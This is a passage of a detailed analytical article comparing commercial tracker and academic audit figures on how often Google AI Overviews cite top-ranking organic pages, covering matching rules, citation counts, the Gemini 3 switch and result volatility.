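Mixing up the two measures has produced some dramatic headlines. In August 2024, Goodwin reported in *Google AI Overviews, organic results overlap jumps to 99%, analysis finds* that 99.5% of overviews in a seoClarity sample of 36,000 keywords cited at least one top-ten page. He concluded that there had been a huge change since an Authoritas study from January 2024, in which only 4.5% of links went to first-page results. But the Authoritas figure is a share of links, while the seoClarity figure is a share of overviews. SE Ranking had also collected overviews that January, and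 85.5% of them linked to at least one top-ten website, so the rise by August was much smaller on that measure.

### How many links each tool detects

Counts of citations per overview range from about 5 to 14, excluding the Ahrefs study that counted no more than three. Seer Interactive's *What It Takes To Rank In Google's AI Overviews in 2026* found an average of 11.4 citations and a maximum of 32 in May 2026, using the same collection service as Grossman and colleagues. That average is more than twice the one in the Ahrefs study published two months earlier.

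Some of this variation comes from Google, since SE Ranking's *AI Overviews Research* found that longer overviews cite more sources. But some must come from the tools. seoClarity's own figures are inconsistent. Its total of 5.1 million citations works out to about 14 per overview. But it also reports that overviews cite an average of three pages from the top 20, and that these make up 56% of all citations, which implies only about five citations per overview. The larger total may include repeated links to the same page. The top-ten share is also uncertain, because seoClarity gives 32% but its breakdown by position adds up to 41%.

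Could the number of links alone explain the gap between Ahrefs and BrightEdge in July 2025? Ahrefs found an average of 1.45 top-ten citations among the three most visible links. If BrightEdge's overviews had the same number and no others, a share of 16.6% would require 8.7 citations per overview. That is a realistic total, close to what Authoritas counted. However, it assumes that none of the less visible links went to a top-ten page, which is unlikely. The other trackers imply more top-ten citations per overview:

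- Surfer's figures give 2.6 (52% of 5).
- SE Ranking's figures give 2.7 (39% of 6.8).
- seoClarity's figures give 2.2 (73% of the three cited pages from the top 20).

If BrightEdge's overviews each had 2.2 to 2.7 top-ten citations, they would need 13 to 16 citations in total to match the share BrightEdge reported. The number of citations per overview therefore probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

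These estimates also make it more likely that Ahrefs' 2026 figure of 1.76 top-ten citations per overview reflects a real decline, unless Ahrefs' tool still misses many links.

### Different searches and different matching

The trackers also sample different searches. In July 2025, BrightEdge found overviews for about 44% of its keywords, while Semrush, another tracking company, found them for 24.6%. By November, the figures were 45% and 15.7%. Samples with such different rates must contain different kinds of searches, so the top-ten share can differ between them even if both companies count accurately.

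The mix of industries can explain only part of this. In BrightEdge's latest snapshot, a sample split evenly between healthcare and restaurants would have a share of about 17%, and an all-healthcare sample 24%. No mix of the nine industries reaches 37%, let alone 76%. The length and wording of the searches may explain more, but outsiders can't test this because BrightEdge does not publish its keywords.

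The studies also define a match differently. Linehan required the same URL in the overview and the results. For its 92.4% figure, SE Ranking required only the same website, so a citation of one Healthline article counts even if a different Healthline article ranks. In the January 2024 Authoritas study, 4.5% of links matched a ranking page exactly and another 1.6% went to a different page on a ranking site, so matching by website would have raised the share from 4.5% to 6.1%.

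Even exact matching requires deciding which addresses count as the same page. The later Authoritas study listed YouTube's desktop and mobile addresses separately, with 3.88% and 2.59% of links. If an overview cites a video at its mobile address and the organic results list the desktop one, a simple comparison finds no match. A tool that doesn't correct for this will report too low a top-ten share. BrightEdge does not explain how it matches addresses, so this could also contribute to its low figure.

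### The end of 100-result pages

Until September 2025, anyone could add "&num=100" to the address of a Google search and get up to 100 results on one page. Many trackers relied on this to collect rankings cheaply. Around 10 September, users began to report that it was failing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Modifies Search Results Parameter, Affecting SEO Tools*. At first it failed about half the time, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Dropping 100 Search Results Parameter* later confirmed that it had stopped working completely. Google responded that the setting "is not something that we formally support", according to the marketing agency Brafton.

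Trackers now had to open around ten pages to collect the results they had previously found on one. According to AccuRanker's *Google Num 100 Update* (2025), the tracking company decided to check the top 30 every day and the top 100 every second week. Ahrefs bought some of its data from suppliers that had used the setting, so it also lost access to many lower rankings. According to Ahrefs' *An update on recent Google changes to SERP monitoring* (2025), the company restored the top 100 for its largest customers on 8 October and began a wider restoration on 29 October. From 14 November it requested 100 results for every keyword in Rank Tracker, its tool for following a site's positions, though a small percentage of searches still returned fewer.

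If a tracker collects only 30 results, a cited page in position 60 is counted as outside the top 100 instead of in positions 11 to 100, and the top-ten share stays the same. Missing results could therefore have inflated the 36.7% of citations that Ahrefs placed outside the top 100 in March 2026, but they can't explain why the top-ten share was so much lower than in July 2025. It is also unclear how much they affected the March study, since its data came from Brand Radar and the log gives a date for full coverage only in Rank Tracker.

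### A decline before Gemini 3

seoClarity is the only one of these companies to report a clear drop in 2025. It ran similar analyses in May and October, and its general page on overviews gives further results that appear to come from the May study, which covered 432,000 keywords.

| | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-20 pages cited per overview | 5 | 3 |
| Overviews citing at least one top-20 page | 97% | 94% |
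| Overviews whose citations all rank in the top ten | 19% | 6% |
| Chance that the top-ranked page is cited | Over 50% | 43% |

seoClarity found fewer top-ranking pages cited per overview, and the top-ranked page itself was cited less often. These declines are better evidence of a real change than the fall in Ahrefs' percentages, because detecting more links can lower the percentage that go to top-ranking pages but can't reduce the number of those pages found.

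Shorter overviews may account for some of the decline. seoClarity found that their average length fell by about 70% between July and August 2025, from 5,300 characters to 1,600, and shorter overviews tend to cite fewer pages. However, an overview that cites fewer pages should be more likely to have all of them rank in the top ten. seoClarity's data show this pattern, with an 89% overlap for overviews that had only one citation. Yet the proportion of overviews whose cited pages all ranked in the top ten fell by two-thirds.

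Google was also showing overviews for many more searches. The share of seoClarity's American desktop keywords with an overview rose from 10% in March 2025 to 30% in September, which alone could have lowered the averages. Tracking a fixed set of keywords would separate the two effects, but seoClarity does not say whether it used the same keywords in both studies.

If the decline was real, at least part of it happened by October 2025, too early for Gemini 3 to have caused it.

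## What academic audits of the results page found

The commercial trackers disagree partly because most of them keep their searches and matching rules private. University researchers have made similar comparisons and published far more about their methods. When they match exact pages, they find that fewer than half of an overview's citations go to top-ranking results, which is much closer to Ahrefs' second figure of 38% than to its first of 76%.

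### What a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 means

Grossman and colleagues compared the URLs cited in each overview with the organic results on the first page. They could do this for 7,439 of their 11,500 searches from December 2025. In the others, Google showed no overview, the overview cited no sources, or Google's Gemini model, which they also tested, cited none. The average Jaccard similarity between the two sets of URLs was 0.18.

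Jaccard similarity is the number of pages two lists share, divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Suppose an overview cites nine pages, the first page of results lists nine, and three appear on both. There are 15 distinct pages, so the similarity is 3/15, or 0.20, but three of the nine citations, or 33%, go to ranking pages. Jaccard similarity is nearly always lower than the share of citations that go to ranking pages, so 0.18 does not mean that the share is 18%.

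The average list lengths allow a rough conversion. If the lists have a and b links and share s of them, the similarity is J = s / (a + b − s), which rearranges to s = J(a + b) / (1 + J). With 9.24 citations and 8.75 organic links on average, this gives:

s = 0.18 × (9.24 + 8.75) / 1.18 ≈ 2.7 shared links

That is about 30% of the 9.24 citations.

The conversion is approximate because it applies a formula for one search to averages over thousands, which can overstate the share of citations that match. For example, if half the searches had no overlap and the other half had a similarity of 0.36, the average would be 0.18. The formula would give 31%, but with lists of equal length only about 26% of citations would match. A second inaccuracy lowers the estimate. The first page held an average of only 8.75 organic links, so some pages in the top ten were on the second page. If overviews cited those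 as often as the rest, the top-ten share would be about 34%.

The overlap also depended heavily on the type of search. The last column below is based on the same conversion and on the assumption that every type had the overall average list lengths.

| Type of search | Jaccard similarity | Approximate share of citations on the first page |
|---|---|---|
| Debate questions | 0.24 | 38% |
| Complex questions from Reddit | 0.21 | 34% |
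| Factual questions | 0.19 | 31% |
| The same questions cut down to keywords | 0.19 | 31% |
| Representative searches by real users | 0.17 | 28% |
| Local searches, such as "near me" | 0.14 | 24% |
| Product questions | 0.12 | 21% |
| Product comparisons | 0.11 | 19% |
| Product keywords from Amazon | 0.08 | 14% |

All of these searches went through the same tool on the same two days, so the range from 14% to 38% comes from differences between the types of search. A tracker with many shopping keywords would report a much lower share than one with many debate questions, but no mix of these nine types would produce a share near 76%.

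The wording of a query mattered less than its subject. Shortening the factual questions to keywords made an overview less likely to appear, but the overlap stayed at 0.19. This makes it less likely that trackers' results differ because some use more full questions than others. But the test covers only short factual questions, and the long conversational searches that Ahrefs now collects separately may give different results.

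The main data come from simulated phone searches, but Grossman and colleagues repeated the comparison for two smaller samples on desktop and found more overlap there. Rank-biased overlap, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists, was 0.31 on desktop and 0.23 on mobile. If Jaccard similarity rose in the same proportion, to about 0.24, around 38% of desktop citations would be on the first page.

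These values are low, but the results of two ordinary search engines can overlap even less. For 100 searches, the rank-biased overlap between Google's organic results and Bing's was 0.14, so an AI Overview resembles Google's first page more closely than Bing's results do.

### Matching websites instead of pages

Xu and colleagues found much more overlap in the spring of 2026. Of their 55,393 trending searches, 7,583 produced an overview, and they compared 7,562 of these with the results page. On average, 31.5% of the domains an overview cited also appeared among the first five links on the results page, 48.0% among the first ten, and 70.2% anywhere on the first page.

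They matched domains (whole websites), while Grossman's team matched individual pages. Links that match by page also match by domain, but links to two different YouTube videos match only by domain.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, applied both rules to the same data. They sent Google 4,706 searches in September 2025, including real Bing searches, questions people had asked ChatGPT, and searches about politics, science and products. They requested the top 100 organic results for each.

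| | Matched by URL | Matched by domain |
|---|---|---|
| In the organic top ten | Under 50% | 47% |
| In the organic top 100 | Under 60% | 73% |

Matching by domain instead of URL raised the overlap with the top 100 by at least 13 points. Kirsten and colleagues give only an upper limit for the URL figures, but they report that overlap was higher by domain, so the URL figure for the top ten must be below 47%. The top-100 figures are less certain because Google stopped returning 100 results on one page that same month, which may have shortened some lists.

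The gap between matching by URL and matching by domain can be much wider when the lists have little in common. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the sources that different AI search engines cited for the same prompts in June 2026. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.0079 by URL and 0.0265 by domain, more than three times as high.

The unusual size of Xu's "first page" also raises the 70.2%. The researchers recorded 241,710 first-page links, or about 32 per search, while Grossman's team counted fewer than nine organic links. Half of Xu's links went to social and video platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. The paper does not explain the total, but the program saved every first-page URL, so the count probably includes rows of videos, social media posts and other search features. Because so many of the links go to large platforms, an overview that cites any YouTube video has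 a good chance of matching one of them by domain.

Social and video platforms alone can't account for the high figure. Of 61,040 citations, 43,641 were to a domain that also appeared on the first page, and 8,081 of those were to these platforms. Even if all 8,081 were to different pages from the ones on the results page, the remaining matches would make up 58% of citations. Other large sites, such as Wikipedia and national newspapers, can also match by domain when the cited page is different, but the counts don't show how often they did.

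The 48.0% for the first ten links is also measured differently from Ahrefs's top-ten share. If the list included search features, ten links might cover only four or five organic results and a row of videos. The second Ahrefs study also counted search features in one test, but it treated a whole row of videos as one block.

Because 29.8% of cited domains were missing from the first page, Xu and colleagues conclude that overviews use a source pool and a prioritisation system distinct from Google's ranking algorithm. The first page alone can't establish this, because a page missing from it may still rank highly in the ordinary algorithm for a fan-out sub-query.

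### The share of results cited and the share of citations that rank

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 44.4% for medical questions. This is a percentage of the top-ranking results, while the 38% from Ahrefs is a percentage of the citations, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. The questions had a median length of 31 words, much longer than ordinary searches. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers compared each overview's citations with the top five organic results by URL, leaving out videos and pages that their software could not read. This left 14,443 top-five results and 23,657 citations, and 6,412 pages appeared on both lists for the same question.

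| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top-five results that the overview cited | 6,412 / 14,443 | 44% |
| Share of citations that went to top-five results | 6,412 / 23,657 | 27% |
| Jaccard similarity, all questions pooled | 6,412 / 31,688 | 0.20 |

All three results describe the same overlap. The first is the most useful to the owner of a top-five page who wants to know how likely it is to be cited. The second is the one to compare with the Ahrefs figures, which are also shares of citations. It is lower than the first because overviews cited more pages than the five results in the comparison. An overview that cited 20 pages, including all of the top five, would score 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

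In other data, the share of citations that go to top-ranking pages can differ just as much from the share of top-ranking pages that are cited. In the second Ahrefs study, 37% of citations went to the organic top ten, but this was only about 1.7 pages per overview, or about 17% of the top-ten results. In Grossman's data, the lists of citations and search results are almost equally long, so both shares are about 30%.

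In the medical data, 327 overviews cited nothing, most often for long and complex questions. These overviews lower the share of top-five results that were cited (44%), because the results for those questions still count as uncited. They don't affect the share of citations that match (27%), because they have no citations to count. If only questions with at least one readable top-five result and one readable cited page are counted, the first share rises to 48% and the second stays at 27%.

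Agnoli and colleagues excluded 3,123 citations and 2,360 top-five results because the pages were unreadable, so the share of all non-video citations that went to the top five is uncertain. It was 24% if none of the excluded citations matched a top-five result, and 33% if every excluded top-five result was also a citation.

These figures cover only five positions, so the top-ten share must be at least as high. In Xu's data, counting the first ten links instead of the first five raised the overlap by about half. The same increase would take the medical figure from 27% to about 41%. This estimate is loose because Xu's data covers trending searches and matches by domain, but it suggests that the overlap for health questions in September 2026 was close to the 37% that Ahrefs found.

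Question length made little difference. For single questions of 44 words or fewer, overviews cited 46.7% of the top-five results, compared with 44.4% overall.

### Which links an audit records

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, recorded links in the text separately from those in the source panel. In 121 overviews with sources, it found an average of 5.83 pages linked in the text and 7.17 in the panel. Every page linked in the text also appeared in the panel.

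Whether an audit counts only the links in the text or the whole panel has a modest effect on the top-ten share. If an average overview cites two top-ten pages, both in the text, the share would be 34% by the first method and 28% by the second. Stopping after three links, as Ahrefs did in July 2025, could change the result by much more.

Some audits find much longer source lists. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 499 English searches on Google from Milan in June and July 2026, signed in to a Google account. They found an average of 16.7 different websites per overview, counting websites instead of pages because the search engines did not always display full addresses. Kirsten and colleagues had found a median of about nine links in September 2025, using some searches from the same public collection. Google may have lengthened its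 source lists since then, but the location, the signed-in account and the extraction method also differed.

Longer citation lists limit the top-ten share however Google chooses its sources, because only ten pages can be in the top ten. If overviews cite 16.7 pages on average, at most 60% of all citations can go to the top ten, even if every overview cites all ten. A share of 76% would require an average of about 13 citations or fewer.

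### How the audits compare with the Ahrefs figures

The table lists the audits by date, with the second Ahrefs study for comparison. The figures for Grossman and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues are the shares of citations calculated above.

| Study | Date of the data | Matched by | Compared with | Share of citations that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025 | URL | Organic top ten | Under 47% |
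| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025 | Domain | Organic top ten | 47% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 7–8 December 2025 | URL | Organic results on the first page | About 30% |
| Ahrefs, second study | Published March 2026 | URL | Organic top ten | 37% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | Domain | First ten links | 48% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16–18 September 2026 | URL | Top five, without videos | 27% |

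The audits that matched by URL are all compatible with a top-ten share of roughly 30% to 45%. None supports BrightEdge's 17% as a general figure, although Grossman's product searches come close to it. Two of the audits took place before Gemini 3 became the default on 27 January 2026. Grossman's team collected its data seven weeks before that date and found a share below the one Ahrefs published in March. Gemini 3 may have changed the citations, but a share as low as 38% could occur without it.

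Three of the four audits used SerpAPI, so a fault in that service could affect all three. Grossman and colleagues compared its results with those from a researcher's own signed-in browser for 100 searches. The overview links from the browser resembled those from SerpAPI as closely as two SerpAPI collections resembled each other. This makes a serious fault unlikely, at least in December 2025.

Grossman's results agree with Ahrefs' less closely on the number of links than on the percentage. Ahrefs counted 4.6 citations per overview, of which about 1.7 were in the organic top ten, while Grossman's averages imply 2.7 matches among 9.24 citations. Grossman's lists therefore contain about 4.6 more links but only about one more match. The searches differ, so this is not a direct test, but it is consistent with Ahrefs' tool having missed links, most of them to lower-ranked pages. In that case, the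 true top-ten share for the Ahrefs searches would be below 37%.

The December data do not contradict the original 76% either, because that figure covered only the most visible links. If the overviews in Grossman's sample had started with similar links (1.9 per overview, 1.45 of them to top-ten pages), only about 1.3 of the other 7.3 links, or 18%, would need to be to top-ten pages for the overall share to be 30%.

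Grossman's data could help test this. The researchers published the URLs they collected and note that Google shows three sources automatically and the rest only after a click. If the published lists keep the original order, anyone could calculate the first-page share for the first three links and for all of them. The difference would show how much counting only the first three can raise the result when the searches, date and tool stay the same.

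The audits can't show whether the share fell. Their overlap figures all date from September 2025 or later, after Ahrefs had published the 76%, so they provide no baseline for measuring a decline. Comparing them with each other doesn't help much, because the figures come from different searches and different definitions of the results page. Grossman's results varied by 24 points between types of search on the same two days. Such differences may explain why overlap with the top ten appears stable by domain (47% in September 2025 and 48% the following spring) but appears to rise by URL (about 30% in December and 37% in the Ahrefs study published in March).

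Grossman and colleagues say their analysis covers only a single point in time, and they released their searches so that others could track later changes. Rerunning the same 11,500 searches with the same settings would show how much the overlap has changed since December 2025.

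## Following the same searches over time

The best way to find out whether Google has changed how it chooses sources is to run the same list of searches before and after, with the same tool and counting rules. A different mix of searches then can't explain a fall in the share of citations that go to top-ten pages, as it might in the two Ahrefs studies.

Even if the list of searches stays the same, Google may show overviews for different ones at the second date, so the comparison should cover only searches that had an overview both times. Google may also have changed its organic rankings in between. And because overviews vary from one load to the next, anyone tracking them needs to measure how much the results differ between two dates when Google has made no major change. Xu and colleagues collected data for 40 days, but they took new trending searches from Google each day, so their study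 doesn't show how the overview for any one search changed.

### SE Ranking's checks around the switch to Gemini 3

SE Ranking came closest to this design. It checked 100,000 US keywords, 5,000 in each of 20 fields, on 10 November, 13 December, 5 January and 29 January. The last check came two days after Gemini 3 became the default. Khromova (2026) published the first results on 11 February in *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews*. Between the two January checks, the share of overviews without any sources rose from 0.11% to 10.63%, and 46.3% of the cited domains disappeared.

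The search consultant Lily Ray posted screenshots of overviews without links, and Rajan Patel, Google's vice-president of engineering for Search, replied that this was a bug and that Google was working on a fix. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Bug Removes Links & Citations* (2026) reported the exchange on 4 February. Khromova warned that she could not separate the effects of the bug from those of the new model.

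In *Gemini 3 impact on AI Overviews*, Deda (2026) repeated the comparison for SE Ranking later in February, after the links had returned. Both reports count only the links in the panel to the right of the overview.

| | Early January, before Gemini 3 | 29 January, with the bug | February, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an overview | 60.85% | 55.21% | 59.73% |
| Overviews without sources | 0.11% | 10.63% | 1.27% |
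| Sources per overview | 11.55 | 12.1 | 15.22 |
| Unique domains cited | 89,262 | About 78,000 | 97,574 |
| Early January's domains no longer cited | – | 46.3% | 42.4% |

The follow-up reversed one of the first report's main conclusions, that AI Overviews cited fewer unique domains than before the switch. Khromova had found 14% fewer (12% by her counts), while Deda found 9.3% more. Under the bug, the share of overviews with 16 to 25 sources had already risen from 14% to 26%, but the share with one to five had also doubled, to 12.63%, so the average did not show the increase. The bug may have been shortening some lists while the new model lengthened others.

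Citations grew much faster than domains. Multiplying the sources per overview by the number of overviews gives about 700,000 citations in early January and 900,000 in February, a rise of 28%. The average domain therefore received 9.2 citations, up from 7.8. Deda takes the extra domains as a sign that Gemini 3 draws on a more diverse set of publishers, but longer source lists would bring in some new domains even if Google chose sources as before.

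The bug could also have affected the second Ahrefs study, since Linehan published it on 2 March without giving the dates of her data. Overviews without sources contain no citations, so they would hardly change the share of citations that go to top-ten pages, but they would lower the average number of citations per overview. If a tenth of Ahrefs' 863,000 results pages had overviews without sources, the rest would average about 5.2 citations instead of 4.6.

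### Why rarely cited domains disappear

The 42.4% loss was almost entirely among domains with few citations. Only one of the 500 most-cited domains disappeared, and the top ten, led by YouTube and Reddit, stayed the same. Deda concluded that Gemini 3 had "protected the established leaders" because it still relied on signals of authority and trust.

The same pattern would appear even if Google had no preference for large sites, because a domain disappears from the data only when it loses all its citations. If each citation independently has the same chance, q, of surviving from one check to the next, a domain with k citations has a probability of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ of remaining. In the first report, 81.39% of domains with three citations remained, which gives a q of about 0.43.

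| Citations before the switch | Predicted share remaining | Khromova's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49.96% for one and two together |
| 2 | 67% | 49.96% for one and two together |
| 3 | 81% | 81.39% (used to set q) |
| 10 | 99.6% | – |
| Hundreds | Almost 100% | All but one of the top 500 |

The prediction matches the 49.96% if about 29% of the domains in that group had two citations and the rest had one, which is plausible. A single survival rate for all sites therefore fits the results well. That rate does not directly measure how often individual links survive, because a domain can lose a citation for one search and gain one for another.

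BrightEdge's *AI Search Engine Citation Volatility* reports a similar pattern across several AI search engines, with frequently cited sources 70 times as stable as rarely cited ones. Some of that difference is also arithmetic, since losing one citation is a 50% drop for a site with two but a 0.2% drop for a site with 500.

It is also unclear how much of the loss was due to Gemini 3. SE Ranking could find out by comparing the loss between its 13 December and 5 January checks, which were 23 days apart, with the loss between its two January checks, which were 24 days apart. If about 46% of domains also disappeared in the earlier period, the January figure was ordinary turnover. Neither report gives the earlier figure.

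Turnover seems to have been high already half a year before the switch. Birkett's *Citation Drift* reports that the tracking company Profound found a monthly domain drift of 59.3% in AI Overviews between June and July 2025, using roughly 80,000 prompts. This percentage isn't directly comparable with SE Ranking's, because SE Ranking counted a domain as remaining if any of the 100,000 searches still led to it.

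Deda also found that citations had become more concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the domains' shares, rose from 1.0 to 1.44. YouTube's 10.74% share of citations in February contributes about 1.15 to the index, or 80% of the total, so the index mostly reflects one site. Her concentration figures for the separate fields are identical to those Khromova published for the period with the bug, so they can't confirm that the increase lasted.

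None of this shows whether Google kept citing the same pages. YouTube could stay in first place with completely different videos, and the top-ten share depends on individual pages.

### The missing before-and-after test

Linehan suggests that Gemini 3 gave query fan-out a bigger role. A direct test would compare the share of citations that came from top-ten pages for the same searches before and after the switch to Gemini 3 on 27 January. Khromova's report doesn't give this share, Deda gives it only for February (19%), and BrightEdge's series stops before the switch, so no published study has tested Ahrefs' explanation directly.

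Deda's 19% is half the 38% that Ahrefs reported a few days later. The overlap was 20% or less for over 60% of SE Ranking's searches and above 40% for only 4.2%, which means few reached the Ahrefs average.

The nearest earlier figures come from SE Ranking's 2024 studies, which used a list of 100,013 keywords in the same 20 fields. The table combines SE Ranking's results for July with Khromova's for November. The last row is the number of links multiplied by the top-ten share.

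| | July 2024 | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an overview | 7.5% | 18.8% | 59.7% |
| Links per overview | 6.9 | 6.8 | 15.2 |
| Top-ten share | 41% | 39% | 19% |
| Top-ten links per overview | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The share halved, as it did in the Ahrefs studies, but the number of top-ten links per overview stayed about the same. Nearly all the added links were to other pages, which rose from about 4 links per overview to 12. More than half of the added links had appeared by early January 2026, when the average was 11.55, which means much of the growth came before Gemini 3.

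This comparison has several weaknesses. SE Ranking counted links in both the text and the panel in 2024, but only those in the panel in 2026. By 2026, Google was also showing overviews for three times as many of the keywords. Deda does not say whether the 19% refers to matching pages or matching websites, and the 2024 totals conflict with SE Ranking's figures for separate fields. The steady count of nearly three top-ten links could be partly a coincidence, but it fits the Ahrefs totals, in which the number of top-ten citations also stayed roughly stable while the number of other citations grew.

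### What 32% more sources could do to the share

If the number of top-ten citations stayed fixed while the average list grew from 11.55 sources to 15.22, the top-ten share would be multiplied by 11.55 / 15.22, or 0.76. The table applies this ratio to four possible starting shares.

| Top-ten share before the switch (assumed) | Top-ten citations per overview | Share with 15.22 sources |
|---|---|---|
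| 25% | 2.9 | 19% |
| 38% | 4.4 | 29% |
| 50% | 5.8 | 38% |
| 76% | 8.8 | 58% |

The longer lists could have lowered the share by about a quarter, but halving it would have taken twice as many sources. For the longer lists alone to bring the share down to Ahrefs' 38%, it would have had to be 50% in early January. The last row is unrealistic in any case, because it would require the average overview to cite almost nine of the ten top-ranking pages, and the trackers' figures imply two or three.

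Longer source lists would lower the top-ten share by less if some of the added sources were also top-ten pages. SE Ranking could check the effect of longer lists by comparing fields, because the lists grew by different amounts. Sources per overview rose by 75.9% for sports and exercise, from 9.61 to 16.9, but by 6.1% for insurance. If the number of top-ten citations had stayed the same, a 30% share would have dropped to 17% in sports and 28% in insurance. A similar fall in both fields would mean that something other than longer lists was responsible.

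### How much two runs of the same search differ

Any comparison over time also includes ordinary variation. Grossman and colleagues measured this variation by sending 100 of their searches to Google twice at the same time. They then repeated the test with a different city, a different type of device, or both. The last two columns convert their Jaccard similarities into the approximate share of links that appeared in both runs, assuming lists of equal length.

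| Difference between the runs | Jaccard, overviews | Jaccard, organic results | Shared links, overviews | Shared links, organic results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.78 | 80% | 88% |
| City | 0.64 | 0.76 | 78% | 86% |
| Device | 0.55 | 0.69 | 71% | 82% |
| City and device | 0.55 | 0.67 | 71% | 80% |

About one in five citations differed between two overviews requested at the same time under the same conditions. Switching from phone to desktop had a much larger effect than moving from New Jersey to Texas. Adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's" lowered the rank-biased overlap between two overviews to 0.49, from 0.69 for identical searches. A tracker that changes its device settings or makes small edits to its keywords can therefore record changes that Google did not make.

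Ahrefs' November 2025 study found more variation over longer gaps. Linehan reported that an overview's content changed between captures 70% of the time, and every 2.15 days on average. She pointed out that Ahrefs did not check daily, so the real rate is probably higher. Her two screenshots for "renters insurance", taken two minutes apart, had different text. The 2.15-day average may therefore depend mainly on how often Ahrefs checked. The meaning hardly changed, though, with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

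In their 20-day study of five AI tools, Makosiewicz and Guan found that between 50% and 83% of citations were gone the next day, but about three-quarters of those came back before the study ended. Of the citations that had lasted at least eight days before disappearing, 96% to 99% returned, while 34% to 41% of those that had lasted one day never returned.

In Google's AI tools, pages with better rankings also tended to keep their citations longer. Combining several captures of the same search and removing duplicates can therefore understate the top-ten share. If an overview always cites the same two top-ten pages, plus three lower-ranked pages that are different each time, every capture has a top-ten share of 40%. After four captures, the combined list contains 14 pages, and only two of them (14%) are in the top ten. This did not affect Linehan's 38% if, as seems likely, Ahrefs used one results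 page per keyword.

### Evidence that many overviews barely change

Some data point to much more stability. For *AI Citation drift*, the search-tracking company SISTRIX took weekly snapshots in six countries from 17 December 2025 to 8 April 2026. For 53% of the AI Overview prompts, the cited domains did not change in 17 weeks. Another 28% had isolated changes, and in the remaining 19%, about 46% of the domains were new each week. SISTRIX checked whether it had saved the same overview repeatedly and found that the text changed from week to week for 87% of the stable prompts.

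SE Ranking had similarly found, when it compared five US states, that overviews cited identical domains in all five for 47% of searches. Both results are for domains, and the cited pages on those domains may have changed more often. Even so, the results suggest that average turnover combines many source lists that barely change with a smaller number that change constantly.

The SISTRIX period includes the switch to Gemini 3, so its result is some evidence against the idea that the new model suddenly halved the top-ten share. Suppose the share was 76% for every type of search before the switch, and that the 53% of overviews with unchanged domains also kept the same pages and rankings. The overall share would then be at least 40%, even if all the other overviews stopped citing top-ten pages.

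That calculation makes generous assumptions, and the SISTRIX result is also hard to reconcile with SE Ranking's longer source lists. If about half of overviews kept exactly the same domains, the other half would need roughly 68% more sources to raise the average by 32%. Alternatively, many of the added sources could be extra pages from domains an overview already cited. The two companies also used different searches, and SE Ranking covered only the United States.

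Longer tracking can help separate daily fluctuation from lasting change. *What 9 months of AI Overview data and 51,000+ tracked events reveal* (Galinos, 2026) describes unexpected citation patterns alongside swings in traffic. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) shows gradual drift more clearly, in the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Within a two-week window, 63% to 67% of the differences in citations between pages of the same website were repeatable. For Gemini, windows two weeks apart had 47% of these differences in common, and windows ten weeks apart had 29%. If AI Overviews drift in a similar way, two studies published seven months apart would find many different pages cited even without a new model. This would not necessarily lower the top-ten share, because one top-ten page can replace another.

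### Collecting overviews and rankings at different times

Ordinary changes in ranking lower the measured overlap when a tracker collects overviews and organic results at different times. If it saves an overview on Monday and the organic results on Friday, a cited page that ranked ninth on Monday may rank eleventh by Friday, and the tracker will count it as a citation from outside the top ten. Some cited pages rise into the top ten between the two dates, but a page in position 60 rarely climbs that far within a few days.

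If we ignore those few, the measured share is roughly the true share multiplied by r, the proportion of top-ten pages still in the top ten when the tracker collects the rankings. The results below assume a true share of 76% and use three values of r.

| Top-ten pages still there (r) | Jaccard similarity of the two top tens | Measured top-ten share |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.78 | 67% |
| 75% | 0.60 | 57% |
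| 50% | 0.33 | 38% |

The first row uses the similarity that Grossman's team found between simultaneous runs, so making two separate requests, even at the same moment, could lower the figure by about nine points. For 76% to fall to 38%, half of the top ten would have to change between the two collections, and rankings do not normally move that fast. Quattr's *AI Overview Citations Have a Shorter Shelf Life Than Blue Links* found in May 2026 data on commercial pages that 12.1% of top-ten pages and 15.3% of overview citations dropped out each day. The 12.1% is almost the same as the difference between Grossman's simultaneous organic results, so much of the daily dropout may be random variation between requests, which does not build up from day to day as a lasting change would.

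Changes in which pages the overviews cite do not lower the share in this way, because the share stays the same if Google swaps one cited page for another of similar rank. Random differences between overviews also average out in samples as large as Ahrefs'. With 863,000 independent overviews, the standard error of the average top-ten share per overview would be at most about 0.05 percentage points.

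Timing could still have contributed to the fall if Ahrefs collected overviews and rankings close together for the first study and far apart for the second. Linehan does not give the interval for either study. But the share can be low even without such a gap, because Grossman's team collected each overview together with its results page and still found little overlap.

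## Reconstructed sub-queries as an explanation

Linehan attributes the fall to Google now taking more of an overview's sources from the results for fan-out sub-queries and fewer from the results for the user's original query. This could produce a share near 38%, but Google does not publish the details that would show whether it did, so researchers have tried to reconstruct the sub-queries with other tools.

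### A worked search

Google's guide gives three possible sub-queries for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The rankings below are invented. Pages that appear only in the last three columns do not rank in the top 100 for the original query.

| Position | Original search | "best herbicides for lawns" | "remove weeds without chemicals" | "how to prevent weeds in lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
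| 1 | Garden centre | Herbicide test | Dandelion guide | Mowing guide |
| 2 | University | Garden centre | Mowing guide | University |
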